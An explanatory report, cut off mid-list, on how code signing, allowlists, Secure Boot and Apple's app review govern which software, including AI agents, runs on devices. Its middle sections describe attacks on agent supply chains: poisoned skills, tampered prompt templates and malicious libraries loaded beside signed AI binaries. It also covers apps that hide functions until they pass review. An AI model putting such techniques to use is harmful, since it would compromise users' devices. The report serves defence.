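# Code signing and trusted execution as controls on which software, including AI agents, may run on devices

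## What signatures, default-deny rules and trusted hardware each decide

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a device can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (Kalu and Davis, 2025) traces the practice to operating system makers, who wanted to keep untrusted programs from running. Microsoft announced its scheme, Authenticode, in June 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0, and Linux distributions such as Debian later built similar checks into their package systems. Phones, computers and other devices now combine signatures with lists of permitted programs, and sometimes with special hardware, to decide what may run.

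Code signing, default-deny rules and trusted hardware are all older than AI agents, in which a language model chooses actions in a loop and tools carry them out. An agent can read files, run commands and send messages, and a user can install one from a stranger in minutes. If neither the device's vendor nor its administrator has approved an agent, how far these controls can constrain it depends on what each one checks. A signature check establishes where a program came from, a default-deny rule determines whether it may run, and trusted hardware lets a remote party find out which code a machine has loaded.

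### One signature check, step by step

Suppose a small company publishes an installer for its agent. Before release, the company runs the file through a hash function, which turns an input of any size into a short value that changes if the input changes. It signs that value with a private key that only it holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature, but not to produce one. The company then attaches the signature to the installer, along with a certificate, a small file that ties the public key to the company's name. An organisation called a certification authority (CA) issues the certificate after confirming the company's identity.

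A user downloads the installer, and the device goes through five steps.

1. It computes the hash of the file it has received.
2. It takes the public key from the certificate and tests whether the signature fits that hash. If somebody changed the code on the way, the test fails.
3. It follows the certificate chain. Up to this point the device knows only that the holder of some key signed the file, and an attacker can make a key and write any name beside it. So the device checks who signed the company's certificate, then who signed that signer's certificate, until it reaches a trust anchor: a key or certificate stored in the device, from which it decides which other signatures to accept.
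4. It checks for revocation, the withdrawal of trust from a certificate, or from one signed program, that the device accepted before. CAs publish lists of revoked certificates and also answer queries online.
5. It reads the timestamp, a countersignature from an independent service with a reliable clock, which shows when the company signed.

A certificate chain makes it easier to recover when a publisher's signing key leaks. In *Security Considerations for Code Signing*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST and the National Security Agency, Cooper, Regenscheid and colleagues (2018) explain that trust anchors are usually the keys of root certificate authorities (CAs), which sit at the top of the chain. If someone steals a publisher's key, the CA can revoke that publisher's certificate and issue another without changing the anchor in millions of devices. Cooper and colleagues advise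 against permanent anchors because a device whose anchor can't be replaced would stay vulnerable if the corresponding private key leaked.

Signatures are timestamped because programs can stay in use after their signing certificates expire. *Ballot CSC-31* (2025), from the CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for publicly trusted certificates, cut the maximum life of code-signing certificates from 39 months to 460 days, starting March 1, 2026. Without a timestamp, the company's installer would stop passing the check when its certificate expired. With one, the device checks whether the certificate was valid at the time of signing. Microsoft's *Time Stamping Authenticode Signatures* says a timestamped signature can remain verifiable even after the certificate is revoked, which helps an honest publisher but is a problem if the signing key has been stolen.

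Whether revoking a certificate blocks files signed with a stolen key depends on the revocation date. Suppose a thief steals a company's key on May 1 and the CA learns of it on June 10. If the CA dates the revocation June 10, everything the thief signed and timestamped in May still passes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026) therefore call for an earlier date where the CA's investigation supports one. If the revocation is dated May 1, the company's April release still passes but the thief's files fail. Under the same rules, a CA has 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has reasonable assurance that the certificate was used to sign "Suspect Code", which includes malware and code with serious vulnerabilities. Revocation does not protect a device that never downloads revocation data.

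### What a valid signature proves

If all five steps succeed, the user knows only where the signed code came from and that it is intact. Microsoft's 2008 specification for Authenticode, quoted by Vuorikoski (2026) in *Best practices for signature verifcation*, warns that the signature "does not convey any information about the intent or quality of the software". A CA checks the applicant's identity but not the program, and the same certificate will also cover whatever the company signs next year.

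The remaining benefit of signing is accountability. Microsoft's *Introduction to Code Signing* bases its case on the premise that publishers who put their names to software will hesitate to distribute harmful code, which requires the names to be real. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a criminal group that sold signatures to ransomware gangs for thousands of dollars. The group very likely used stolen American and Canadian identities to pass the checks of Microsoft's own signing service, and it obtained certificates that were each valid for 72 hours. Customers used them on malware that posed as Teams or AnyDesk. Microsoft revoked more than a thousand certificates.

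Another attacker breached the CA itself. According to Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file* (2026), the attacker sent a malicious file to the CA's support staff, accessed the codes for approved orders and collected "extended validation" certificates, which require stricter identity checks. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates and tied 27 of them to the attacker. In both cases, the malware passed a signature check that was working as designed on the victim's device.

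An Authenticode signature protects the integrity of a file's executable code but leaves some other parts of the file open to change. Microsoft (2013) reported that somebody had modified a few signed installers to download a different program, and the signatures stayed valid. It advised that a signed program must itself verify any program it downloads. A more recent attack leaves the signed file unchanged. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Hide Malware Behind Signed ChatGPT and Claude Binaries* recounts research that the security company Check Point published on October 27, 2026. Fake AI applications on GitHub contained genuine signed programs from OpenAI and Anthropic, with a malicious library placed beside them that the genuine programs loaded when they started.

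Why sign, then? Kalu and Davis give what seems to me the best answer, which is that a signature travels with the file.

Package registries such as npm and PyPI, from which developers download ready-made components, authenticate publishers and log uploads. The paper argues that the need for signing beyond this depends on how many parties a user has to rely on. If there are only two, a producer and a user who already know each other, signing is optional. If the third is a hardened registry, it can make signing redundant for direct downloads. But when a file arrives through a mirror, a company proxy or a USB stick, the registry's protections no longer apply, and the signature becomes the main defence. This is a position paper based on assumptions, with no measurements, though it cites the 2013 breach of the RubyGems registry, which is a good reason to be wary of trusting the middle party. The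 argument establishes that a signature can still verify a file's origin and integrity after it passes through several intermediaries, but not that the publisher was trustworthy.

### When a device can refuse, and by what rule

A device can refuse code at three points. At start-up, built-in firmware checks the code that launches the operating system. At installation, a phone may reject any app not signed with its store's key. When a program, driver or library is loaded or run, the operating system checks it just before the processor executes it. The CA/Browser Forum's section on *Certificate operational periods and key pair usage periods* allows for verification at any of these points, during download, or in a later forensic investigation.

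The timing of a check determines which programs it catches. A check at installation does not stop a program that a user copies into a folder and opens. A check at run time does, and it could have caught the malicious library in the fake AI applications if the rule covered libraries. However, it applies only to what the operating system treats as a program, so it does not cover scripts run by an approved interpreter such as Python. Cooper and colleagues also mention a less strict option, in which the system lets an unsigned application run but withholds protected resources from it.

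A check needs a rule that turns its result into a decision. Default allow lets everything run except what is on a denylist, while default deny lets only explicitly allowed software run, usually through an allowlist. The table applies both rules to five invented programs on an office computer. It also applies a third rule, which many people consider strict, that allows any program with a valid signature from a publicly trusted publisher.

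| Program | Default allow, with a denylist | Default deny, with an allowlist | Any valid signature is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word processor: signed, on the allowlist | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| In-house payroll tool: unsigned, on the allowlist | Runs | Runs | Does not run |
| Old ransomware: unsigned, on the denylist | Does not run | Does not run | Does not run |
| New malware: signed with a fraudulent certificate, on neither list | Runs | Does not run | Runs |
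| AI agent from an honest start-up: signed, on neither list | Runs | Does not run | Runs |

Default allow fails on new malware because it lets unfamiliar programs run. Default deny blocks unfamiliar programs, so it stops malware nobody has heard of, but it also makes an employee with a good use for a legitimate new agent wait for an administrator. The signature requirement in the last column is formally a default-deny rule, but its allowlist consists of everyone who can obtain a certificate. It therefore allows both unfamiliar programs, as default allow does, and the only additional program it blocks is the harmless payroll tool.

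Most rules have exceptions. A manual override lets a user or administrator run software that the rule would block. Cooper and colleagues describe operating systems that ask the user or administrator whether to trust a developer because the system's vendor has not vetted the application. They also list, among the threats to code signing, verifiers that let users trust untrustworthy signers. When the software is an AI agent, the person who can override the rule is often the person who wants the agent.

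Grandfathered software is older software that a new rule exempts so that existing devices keep working. The cut in certificate lifetimes has a similar effect on a small scale. A certificate issued in the last days of February 2026 may remain valid until May 2029, while one issued a week later must expire within 460 days. Such exemptions make a new rule easier to accept, but attackers can also use them to identify targets.

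### Trusted hardware

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that shields code and data from the rest of the device, including its operating system. Even an administrator account or malware that has taken over the operating system should not be able to read or alter what runs inside the TEE.

Attestation is a signed statement from a device's hardware about which code has been loaded. It lets another party check the code, whereas in an ordinary signature check the device verifies a file for itself. For instance, a company server might release customer records only to a machine running a specific version of a specific program. The server enforces that rule, and attestation only reports which code is loaded. Attestation also doesn't make the code safe, because the report can be accurate even when the program is harmful.

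### The parts of an AI agent

Signatures suit conventional applications well because these are mostly code that the publisher finished before release. An AI agent's behaviour comes from several kinds of material, much of which arrives after signing.

The program runs the loop that sends text to the model, reads the reply and calls tools. If the publisher ships it as an ordinary executable, a program signature covers it as it would any other executable.

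Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained language model. Many agents use a model on the maker's servers, so the device has no weights to check. Weights stored on the device can be signed with a separate kind of signature. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) describes the OpenSSF Model Signing format, in which the signature covers hashes of every file in a model's folder. The chip maker NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way, but somebody still has to set up verification on the download path by hand.

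People who run models locally seldom use the weights that the developer released. They use a compressed, or "quantized", copy, often from a third party. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) studied 198 of the 200 most-downloaded repositories of one popular compressed format and found none for which an outsider could rebuild a file bit for bit from the information on record. The obstacle is poor record-keeping more than mathematics. After supplying two kinds of missing build detail for four repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight target files exactly on standard PC processors. Signing the compressed copy would not solve the problem, because the signature would show who compressed it but not whether it is faithful to the original.

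Instructions are the texts that tell the model how to behave, from the maker's standing orders to the user's request. A publisher could sign the ones that ship with the program or the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) finds that publishers commonly sign the weights or the packaged program but not the templates and configuration files, which an attacker can then change. Signing the entire bundle and checking it when the model runs defeats the attack in that paper, but it cannot help with what the user types or with a web page that the agent reads during a task.

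Skills are add-ons of instructions, and sometimes code, that an agent loads to perform a task. In the common format, which Anthropic introduced in October 2025, a skill is a folder containing a plain-language file called SKILL.md and optional scripts and reference material (Li, Wu and colleagues, *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, 2026). *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) rightly calls this file "operational text", since it steers which skill the agent chooses and how the agent behaves, even though it looks like documentation. A skill may direct the agent to run a script that downloads more code, and one approval from the user can cover everything the skill does afterwards. The major community marketplaces require no security review. Li and colleagues cite a scan of 42,447 skills in which 26.1% had at least one vulnerability, and a campaign in February 2026 that compromised at least 1,184 skills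 in one marketplace.

The signature on the agent's program covers none of these later additions. *SoK* (2026) recommends that authors sign their skills, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) leaves a protocol for doing so to future work. Signing would make impersonation harder, but a malicious author could still sign a malicious skill. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) instead ties human approval to how thoroughly someone has verified the skill. A person must confirm every irreversible action an unverified skill takes, but once the skill is verified, only actions outside its declared abilities need confirmation.

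Tools raise a similar problem because an agent's signature does not cover the MCP servers that provide many of them, though a server can have its own signature. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol. Users typically install it straight from a source repository with no mandatory review, and it may run on their machine with their own access.

Agents also fetch ordinary software packages, which Kalu and Davis see as creating a new trust boundary between the AI intermediary and the people who rely on its output. A coding agent may suggest or install a package with a deceptive name. Their example from before the agent era is solana-py, a 2022 package that impersonated the legitimate solana library and stole cryptocurrency keys. They argue that an agent could verify signatures before it includes a component, which would leave an auditable trail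 and make trusted publishers harder to impersonate. This works if somebody has told the agent whose signatures to accept. If the agent checks only that a signature is valid, an attacker can sign a deceptively named package in his own name and pass. The proposal also relies on the agent to verify signatures, which is reasonable if the administrator trusts the agent but of little use against an agent that nobody has vetted.

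The publisher's signature cannot cover code that the agent writes while running, because that code did not exist when the publisher signed the program. The device could require a new signature, but if the agent signed its own scripts automatically, the signature would show only that the agent had written them. The remaining control is containment, which limits the files, network connections and functions that a running program can reach, regardless of who signed it.

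## Secure Boot on personal computers: signed start-up code and slow revocation

An operating system can check or contain a program only if the operating system itself is intact. Malware that starts before the operating system, known as a bootkit, can turn those protections off. PCs defend against bootkits with Secure Boot, which Microsoft introduced in Windows 8. Secure Boot is part of UEFI, the standard for the firmware that starts a PC before Windows or Linux loads. It never examines an AI agent, because its checks end when the operating system takes over. It helps control agents indirectly, because Windows can reliably enforce rules about applications only if no hostile code ran first.

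### Who holds the keys

Secure Boot blocks start-up code by default, and the firmware stores two lists that determine what may run. The allowed database (DB) contains the certificates whose signatures the firmware accepts. The revoked database (DBX) contains certificates and individual programs that the firmware must block, even if DB would allow them.

To prevent tampering, any change to the DB or DBX list must be signed with a Key Exchange Key (KEK), and any change to the set of KEKs must be signed with the Platform Key (PK). According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates* (2025), the PK typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer. A PC may hold one KEK from Microsoft and others from the manufacturer. Any KEK owner can change both lists, but in practice Microsoft issues the revocations.

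Microsoft can block a boot program on a Dell laptop, for example, by signing a DBX entry with its own KEK and sending it through Windows Update, without involving Dell. But it needs Dell's signature to replace its KEK. That became important in 2026, when Microsoft's KEK expired.

When someone presses the power button, the checks run in this order:

1. The firmware checks the drivers stored on add-in hardware such as graphics and network cards. These drivers are called option ROMs.
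2. It checks the boot loader, the program that will load the operating system. On a Windows PC this is Windows Boot Manager.
3. If the boot loader passes, the firmware hands control to it. The boot loader then verifies Windows, loads it into memory and starts it.

Microsoft's certificates also affect rival operating systems. Eclypsium, a firmware security company, says that every modern Linux distribution that supports Secure Boot relies on a small boot loader called shim, which Microsoft signs.

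Manufacturers must protect the Platform Key, and some have done it badly. The security company Binarly found that more than 800 device models from Dell, Lenovo, HP and others had shipped with test Platform Keys marked "DO NOT TRUST", which later leaked on GitHub. Anyone who has a PC's Platform Key can approve a new KEK and use it to approve any boot program.

### Why signed boot code stays dangerous

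Fixing a boot loader does not cancel the signature on the old version. Suppose a publisher finds a serious flaw in its 2019 boot loader and releases a corrected one. The 2019 file still has a genuine signature, so if an attacker puts it back, even on a PC that has the correction, the firmware accepts it until DBX, the firmware's revocation list, covers it.

In 2020, Eclypsium's researchers disclosed BootHole, a buffer overflow in GRUB2, the boot loader of virtually every Linux distribution. A buffer overflow is a bug in which a program writes more data into memory than it has set aside room for. BootHole also exposed Windows PCs, because a PC that accepts Microsoft's certificate for third-party boot loaders will start a signed but vulnerable GRUB2 even if its owner has never used Linux. The remedy therefore depended on adding the vulnerable versions to DBX on both Windows and Linux machines.

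BlackLotus, the bootkit that Microsoft began to counter in May 2023, exploits a rollback flaw in which the firmware accepts older, vulnerable versions of Windows Boot Manager. According to Eclypsium, the malware disables BitLocker disk encryption and a Windows feature that protects the code of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Installing it requires administrator rights or physical access, which most strangers on the internet lack. An AI agent has the required access if a user has given it administrator rights.

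Microsoft released its first protections on May 9, 2023, but administrators had to turn them on by hand. According to Ogbuanya (2024), in *Revoking vulnerable Windows boot managers*, Microsoft first tried to block only the dangerous versions, using a policy that blocked boot managers by version number and DBX entries for those the policy did not reach. Microsoft then found several ways around these protections. In April 2024 it switched to a much broader measure, revoking Windows Production PCA 2011, the certificate it had used to sign all its earlier boot managers.

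A list of bad boot manager versions has to be complete to work. Revoking the signing certificate also blocks old boot managers whose flaws nobody has found yet, but it blocks harmless ones too.

The revocation is optional for now. Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) describes a final phase in which Windows updates will apply it to all capable PCs, with no way to decline. As of June 2026, Microsoft had not set a date for this phase, and it has promised at least six months' notice. The phase could therefore start no earlier than December 2026, three years and seven months after the first protections.

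### What revocation breaks

The revocation has been delayed because installation disks, recovery sticks and network servers all contain their own copies of the boot manager, and it blocks every copy signed with the 2011 certificate. Microsoft warns that existing Windows installation media will not start a PC that has applied the revocation until someone updates the boot manager on that media. A recovery stick made in 2022 would fail on such a PC, and its owner would probably not find out until they needed it.

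Offices that install Windows over the network have a harder problem. The usual method, PXE, can offer only one boot manager to the PCs that connect, as the Microsoft architect Scott Shell explained in a question session covered by Windows Latest's *Microsoft conducted an AMA about Secure Boot* (2026). A boot manager with the 2011 signature cannot start PCs that have applied the revocation, and one with the 2023 signature cannot start PCs that still lack the new certificate. To keep network installation working throughout, the administrator has to add the certificate to every PC, then switch the server's boot manager, and only then apply the revocation, so one PC without the certificate can delay the process for all the others.

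Some manufacturers now ship PCs with only the 2023 certificates, according to Windows Latest's *Microsoft answers your questions as Secure Boot is set to expire* (2026), and those machines cannot start from older media. The article suggests that organisations with both kinds of PC keep two USB sticks, one with each signature.

The revocation also depends on firmware that Microsoft did not write and cannot test in every combination. Microsoft's list of known problems includes VMware virtual machines that fail to start after the change. Microsoft blocks the change on some HP and Arm-based PCs until they get new firmware, and machines with Symantec's disk encryption cannot apply it at all. A mistake is hard to undo because the revocation entry is stored in the firmware, where it survives reformatting the disk and remains for as long as the owner keeps using Secure Boot.

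To avoid disruption, Microsoft does not plan to deploy the revocation in companies itself and leaves the timing to them. That is hard to reconcile with a final phase that nobody can decline. The caution is still defensible, because a faulty revocation can stop thousands of healthy PCs at once, whereas BlackLotus threatens machines that an attacker already has administrator rights on or can physically reach. But it has left PCs on default settings accepting boot managers with a publicly known flaw for more than three years.

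Newer boot managers should make the next revocation less drastic. At start-up, each compares its own security version number with one stored in the firmware, and stops if its own is lower. Microsoft can then retire a flawed version by raising the stored number, without revoking a certificate. Older boot managers do not make this comparison, so Microsoft still has to revoke the 2011 certificate. Each time Microsoft raises the number, people will have to update their recovery disks again.

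### The 2011 certificates expire

The 2011 certificates expired while the revocation was still pending. Almost every Windows PC sold since 2012 has relied on them, although Microsoft lists the Copilot+ PCs released in 2025 as exceptions. The replacement certificates are valid until 2038.

| 2011 certificate | Expired | What Microsoft signs with it | 2023 replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA 2011 | June 24, 2026 | Changes to DB and DBX | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA 2023 |
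| Microsoft UEFI CA 2011 | June 27, 2026 | Third-party boot loaders, such as Linux's shim, and option ROMs | Microsoft UEFI CA 2023 for boot loaders; Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA 2023 for option ROMs |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA 2011 | October 19, 2026 | The Windows boot loader | Windows UEFI CA 2023 |

Splitting the third-party certificate in two lets administrators accept the drivers on add-in cards without also accepting other companies' boot loaders.

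Fakti.bg's *Windows is moving to a new version of Secure Boot*, published after the October date, reports that PCs that missed the update continue to start normally. The expiry limits what Microsoft can sign from now on, but the firmware still accepts what Microsoft signed before. The expiry therefore does nothing against BlackLotus, because a flawed boot manager with a 2011 signature still runs until somebody adds the certificate to DBX.

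PCs without the new certificates lose protection against vulnerabilities discovered later. Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) says that applications and ordinary Windows updates are unaffected, but that new revocations and fixes for the boot manager no longer arrive. If researchers discover another bootkit in 2027, Microsoft will sign the DBX entry with its new KEK, and a PC that has only the old KEK will reject the entry and keep accepting the vulnerable program. Such a PC may also reject new Linux boot loaders and add-in cards that have only 2023 signatures. The Windows installer will eventually halt upgrades on PCs without the new certificates, though version 26H2, released in September 2026, still installs.

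Microsoft's engineers say that a late PC can still catch up, and the key hierarchy supports this in most cases, although Eclypsium calls the gap permanent. Before the old KEK expired, Microsoft signed the update that adds the new DB certificates, and Shell said that such packages will keep working indefinitely. Replacing the KEK requires a signature from the manufacturer's PK, which did not expire. Arden White of Microsoft confirmed that the update procedure stays the same after the deadlines. However, if the manufacturer never signed a new KEK for a machine, Windows has no new KEK to install, and Eclypsium's description is close to the truth. That machine can still receive the new DB certificates and start current boot managers, but it will get no further revocations.

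### How far the update has got

The Secure Boot certificate update covers more than a billion devices, according to TechCentral.ie's *Microsoft prepares to refresh Secure Boot's digital certificate* (2026). The first automatic wave began on January 13, 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). Microsoft grouped PCs by model, firmware version and firmware date, and sent the certificates automatically only to groups in which enough earlier updates had succeeded. Popular new models often waited longer than old ones, because a larger group needs more successful updates before Microsoft can be statistically confident. The gradual rollout excluded Windows servers, so their administrators had to start the update themselves.

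By June, Microsoft expected to have cleared the vast majority of the systems that send it diagnostic data. Clearing a group did not guarantee that every PC in it would be updated. HP found that some of its PCs got stuck at a BitLocker screen and failed to install the certificates. Windows Latest's *Microsoft confirms Secure Boot update failing on some Windows 11 PCs* (2026) reported that in July Microsoft paused the update on a set of devices that needed new firmware, some of which did not exist yet.

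The rollout was still under way in autumn. The Japanese trade article *26H2初の月例更新で何が変わる* (@IT, 2026) reports that the October 13 Windows update again widened the group of PCs that receive the new certificates automatically. The last of the old certificates expired six days later.

In September, Centrum.cz's *Certifikáty oficiálně vyprší už v říjnu 2026* noted that Microsoft had not published how many PCs still lacked the new Secure Boot certificates. Microsoft's June 24 notice to administrators, *Best practices for deploying Secure Boot certificate updates* (2026), mentions only that "many" individuals and organisations had finished updating.

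Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026) explains that unsupported versions of Windows do not get the new Secure Boot certificates unless the owner joins Microsoft's Extended Security Updates programme. Windows 10 lost ordinary support in October 2025 but still ran on 26.92% of active Windows PCs in France in June 2026, according to StatCounter data in Clubic's *Windows ne mettra plus à jour certains PC*. The data do not separate out PCs in the extended programme, so the figure is at best an upper limit on the share of Windows PCs in France that lack the certificates for this reason.

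A PC's age also matters. Kundu reports in *Microsoft's Windows Secure Boot certificates just expired* that Dell is leaving out devices whose service life ended before 2026, and that HP's new firmware does not work on PCs from 2018 or earlier. Windows Update may still deliver the certificates to some old PCs, but if the firmware has no copy of its own, a reset to factory settings erases them, and the PC may then fail to start.

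### What an owner can override

The simplest way to override Secure Boot is to switch it off in the firmware's settings menu, after which the PC will start unsigned code. Microsoft advises against doing this to get around the expired certificates, but it is the first step in the company's recovery instructions for a PC that no longer starts after the revocation. The owner turns Secure Boot off, resets its keys to the manufacturer's defaults, repairs or reinstalls Windows, and turns Secure Boot on again. The reset removes the revocation, so the PC accepts the old boot managers again.

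Leaving Secure Boot off for longer can prevent the PC from starting after Secure Boot is turned back on. Windows does not update the certificates while Secure Boot is off, because some firmware handles the change badly in that state, but Microsoft still replaces the boot manager with the version that has a 2023 signature. If the owner later turns Secure Boot back on and DB contains only the 2011 certificate, the firmware blocks the new boot manager and the PC does not start. Even a PC with the new certificates is at risk, since turning Secure Boot off can restore the old defaults. Someone then has to add the missing certificate in person, for example by running Microsoft's repair program from a USB stick.

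Many PCs also let owners enrol their own keys, so owners can decide what may start while keeping the signature check. An owner who replaces the manufacturer's Platform Key can choose the KEKs, and through them control the contents of DB and DBX. A company could use this to accept only boot loaders it has signed itself. Some organisations do use customised key sets, and Shell said Microsoft had relaxed one of its checks to avoid breaking BitLocker on their machines.

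Owners who do this take over the manufacturer's and Microsoft's work as well as their powers. If they remove Microsoft's certificates from DB, they must sign the Windows boot manager themselves before Windows will start, and do the same for add-in card drivers that Microsoft signed. If they remove Microsoft's KEK, its new revocations no longer take effect on the PC unless they add them to DBX themselves.

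## Apple's iPhone and Mac: mandatory signing with and without an override

A PC owner can switch Secure Boot off or install other keys. An iPhone owner can do neither, and the phone checks the signature of every app as well as the start-up code. A Mac also checks downloaded programs, but its owner can open one that fails.

### Signing on the iPhone

Once an iPhone has started, its kernel runs only code signed with a certificate that Apple issued. This rule covers both Apple's own apps and third-party apps, according to Apple's *App code signing process in iOS, iPadOS, tvOS, visionOS, and watchOS*. To publish an app, a developer joins Apple's developer programme, and Apple verifies the real-world identity of the person or company before issuing a certificate. The developer then signs the app and submits it to the App Store, where every app must pass both automated and human review, according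 to Apple's *Intro to app security for iOS and iPadOS*.

The check also covers the libraries an app loads. Apple gives each developer a ten-character team identifier, and an app may load only libraries that came with the system or that carry the app's own team identifier. The malicious library that attackers placed beside genuine OpenAI and Anthropic programs would fail this check, because the attackers could not sign it under either company's identifier.

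An app's signature also covers its entitlements, which are permissions to use particular system functions. Apple's *App Review Guidelines* give CarPlay audio as an example of a function open only to certain apps. An app can't add an entitlement to itself after signing, because the change would invalidate the signature.

Developers need to test apps before Apple has reviewed them, and companies write staff apps that never go into a public store. Both use a provisioning profile, a file that specifies which apps from outside the store a phone may run. A sample profile in the developer guide *code signing* contains the developer's certificate, the app's entitlements, the identifier of one phone and an expiry date.

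A company that Apple admits to its enterprise programme can get a profile for running in-house apps on its employees' devices. An employee approves the profile in Settings, or the company installs the app through its device management system and the phone trusts it automatically. The company can also stop employees from approving apps from unknown developers. But when someone first opens an in-house app, the phone must confirm with Apple that the app may run, so Apple can still block software that a company wrote for its own staff.

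iOS applies the signing rule to memory as well as files. On most computers, a program can write new machine instructions into memory and then execute them. iOS blocks this, and a security handbook on Safari Books Online describes one exception, the compiler that speeds up JavaScript in Apple's browser. An app may still contain an interpreter, because the interpreter's own code is signed and the script it reads counts as data. This means the kernel can't distinguish an agent following a downloaded script from a game loading a new level, so Apple relies on its reviewers to do that.

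### What review missed in 2013

An app can pass Apple's review and behave differently after release. Wang, Lu and colleagues demonstrated this in *Jekyll on iOS* (2013) with an app they had deliberately made vulnerable to remote attack. After Apple approved it, they exploited the vulnerability to run pieces of the app's signed code in a new order, which gave it harmful functions that had not existed during review. Because they added no code, the app still passed the signature check.

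The app was in the store for only a few minutes in March 2013, according to MacSurfer, and the researchers attacked only their own devices. They then withdrew it. They told Apple months before they published, according to Virus Bulletin's *Greetz from academe* (2014). Long Lu, one of the researchers, said that Apple's review mostly examined an app's code without running it, and that logic an app assembles later is hard to detect that way.

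One app in 2013 doesn't show how much Apple's reviewers catch today. But an AI agent can change its behaviour after review even without a planted flaw, because its model chooses which tools to call and in what order. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can also replace it after Apple approves the app.

### Guideline 2.5.2 and apps that write apps

Apple prohibits such changes in Guideline 2.5.2, which requires apps to be self-contained and forbids them to "download, install, or execute code which introduces or changes features or functionality". Apps that teach programming may download code if the user can view and edit all of it. Guideline 4.7 also allows chatbots, plug-ins and small web-based programs that are not part of the app Apple reviewed. The developer is responsible for them and needs Apple's permission to give them access to the phone's native functions.

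This wording allows an agent app to send a request to a model on a server and carry out the reply with functions that Apple has already reviewed. The app would probably break the rule if it downloaded a skill with a script and ran the script to gain a new function. A skill made only of plain-language instructions is harder to classify, because it can change what the agent does without containing code in the ordinary sense.

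Apple's best-known disputes under 2.5.2 involve "vibe coding" apps, in which the user describes a program and a model writes it. One such app, Anything, launched on the iPhone in November 2025. Apple began blocking its updates in December, according to MacRumors' *Apple Pulls Vibe Coding App 'Anything' From App Store, Escalating Enforcement* (2026). By March 2026 Apple was also holding back updates to two similar apps, Replit and Vibecode.

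MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps* (2026) describes the changes Apple wanted from Replit and Vibecode. Replit displayed generated apps inside its own window and expected Apple's approval if it opened them in an external browser instead. This change matters because a program that runs in the browser leaves the reviewed app unchanged. Vibecode was told it would probably pass if it stopped generating software for Apple devices.

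Anything's co-founder, Dhruv Amin, submitted an update that moved previews to a browser too. Apple rejected the update and removed the app on March 26. The app returned on April 3, but index.vn, relaying a TechCrunch report, says Apple has removed it twice.

According to TechRepublic's *The Hidden Problem With ‘Vibe Coding’ Apps on Apple’s App Store*, Apple says it objects to apps that change their function after review, not to vibe coding itself. That principle is coherent, but Apple's enforcement is harder to defend. The developer blog post *Updates to Vibe Coding Apps Rejected From the App Store* asks why Apple blocked only the updates if the apps had been breaking a long-standing rule. It also cites a report that Vercel's v0, a similar tool, did not face the same restrictions. Apple also rejected a change from Anything that was roughly the same as the one Replit expected would win approval.

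*Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification* (Mendes, 2026) reports that Apple added a rule against deliberate deception on October 16, 2026. Some developers had hidden a function that produces fake nude images until their apps passed review. Under the new Guideline 2.5.19, Apple can remove developers who do this from both the App Store and its developer programme, according to *Apple запретила в App Store приложения, «раздевающие» фото с помощью ИИ* (2026). The penalty is imposed after the deception has occurred, and it deters only developers who can't easily return under another name.

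### Other stores in the European Union

Since March 2024, the EU's Digital Markets Act has required Apple to let iPhone users install apps from other companies' stores. The law still allows Apple to take measures strictly necessary to protect the phone's integrity. Developers in the EU can distribute iPhone apps through alternative stores or from their own websites, but only after Apple approves each app in a process it calls notarization. Japan also allows alternative stores. In June 2026, Apple replaced its references to the EU and Japan with "some markets and certain platforms", according to ConductAtlas' *Apple App Store Review Guidelines* (2026).

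iPhone notarization uses a shortened version of the App Store's rules. It leaves out those on payments, on most kinds of offensive content and on whether an app is useful enough to deserve a place. It keeps the rules on privacy and hidden features, and it keeps 2.5.2. An agent that Apple rejects for running downloaded code therefore can't get onto European iPhones through another store. The Digital Markets Act took away Apple's monopoly on distributing apps, but Apple can still refuse to let one run.

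### Gatekeeper and notarization on the Mac

Mac users everywhere can download programs from any website. Gatekeeper, a part of macOS, checks a downloaded program when the user first opens it. It looks for a developer's signature and Apple's notarization, according to Apfelpatient.

Notarization is less demanding on the Mac than on a European iPhone. The developer signs the program with an Apple-issued certificate and uploads it, and Apple's automated system scans it for malicious components. If the scan finds none, Apple issues a ticket, which the developer can attach to the program. Guideline 2.5.2 does not apply, so a notarized Mac program may download and run any code. Apple does not, however, let Mac App Store apps download code that adds functions.

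If a program fails the check, macOS blocks it, but the user can override the block. Through macOS 14, the user could do this in seconds by holding the Control key, clicking the program and choosing Open. macOS 15, released in September 2024, removed that shortcut. The user now has to try to open the program, dismiss the warning, find the program's name under Privacy & Security in System Settings, click "Open Anyway" and enter an administrator's password. The extra steps give users time to reconsider but don't tell them anything more about the program.

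Apple had good reason to lengthen the override procedure, because criminals were guiding victims through the old one. Criminals can also avoid the override by getting their malware notarized. Jamf's *From ClickFix to code signed* describes an installer for a password stealer called MacSync that Apple had notarized. The installer's window still displayed instructions to right-click and choose Open, although notarization had made that step unnecessary. Jamf, which sells management and security software for Apple devices, found that Apple had not yet revoked the program.

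A more elaborate case followed in July 2026. Help Net Security's *New macOS malware steals passwords by posing as Apple’s crash-reporting tool* (2026) describes CrashStealer, which Jamf's researchers also discovered. The attack worked in stages:

1. The victim downloaded an installer for a program called Werkbit, which had a valid developer signature and a notarization ticket, so Gatekeeper let it open.
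2. Werkbit fetched a file from GitHub, which led it to a script on another server.
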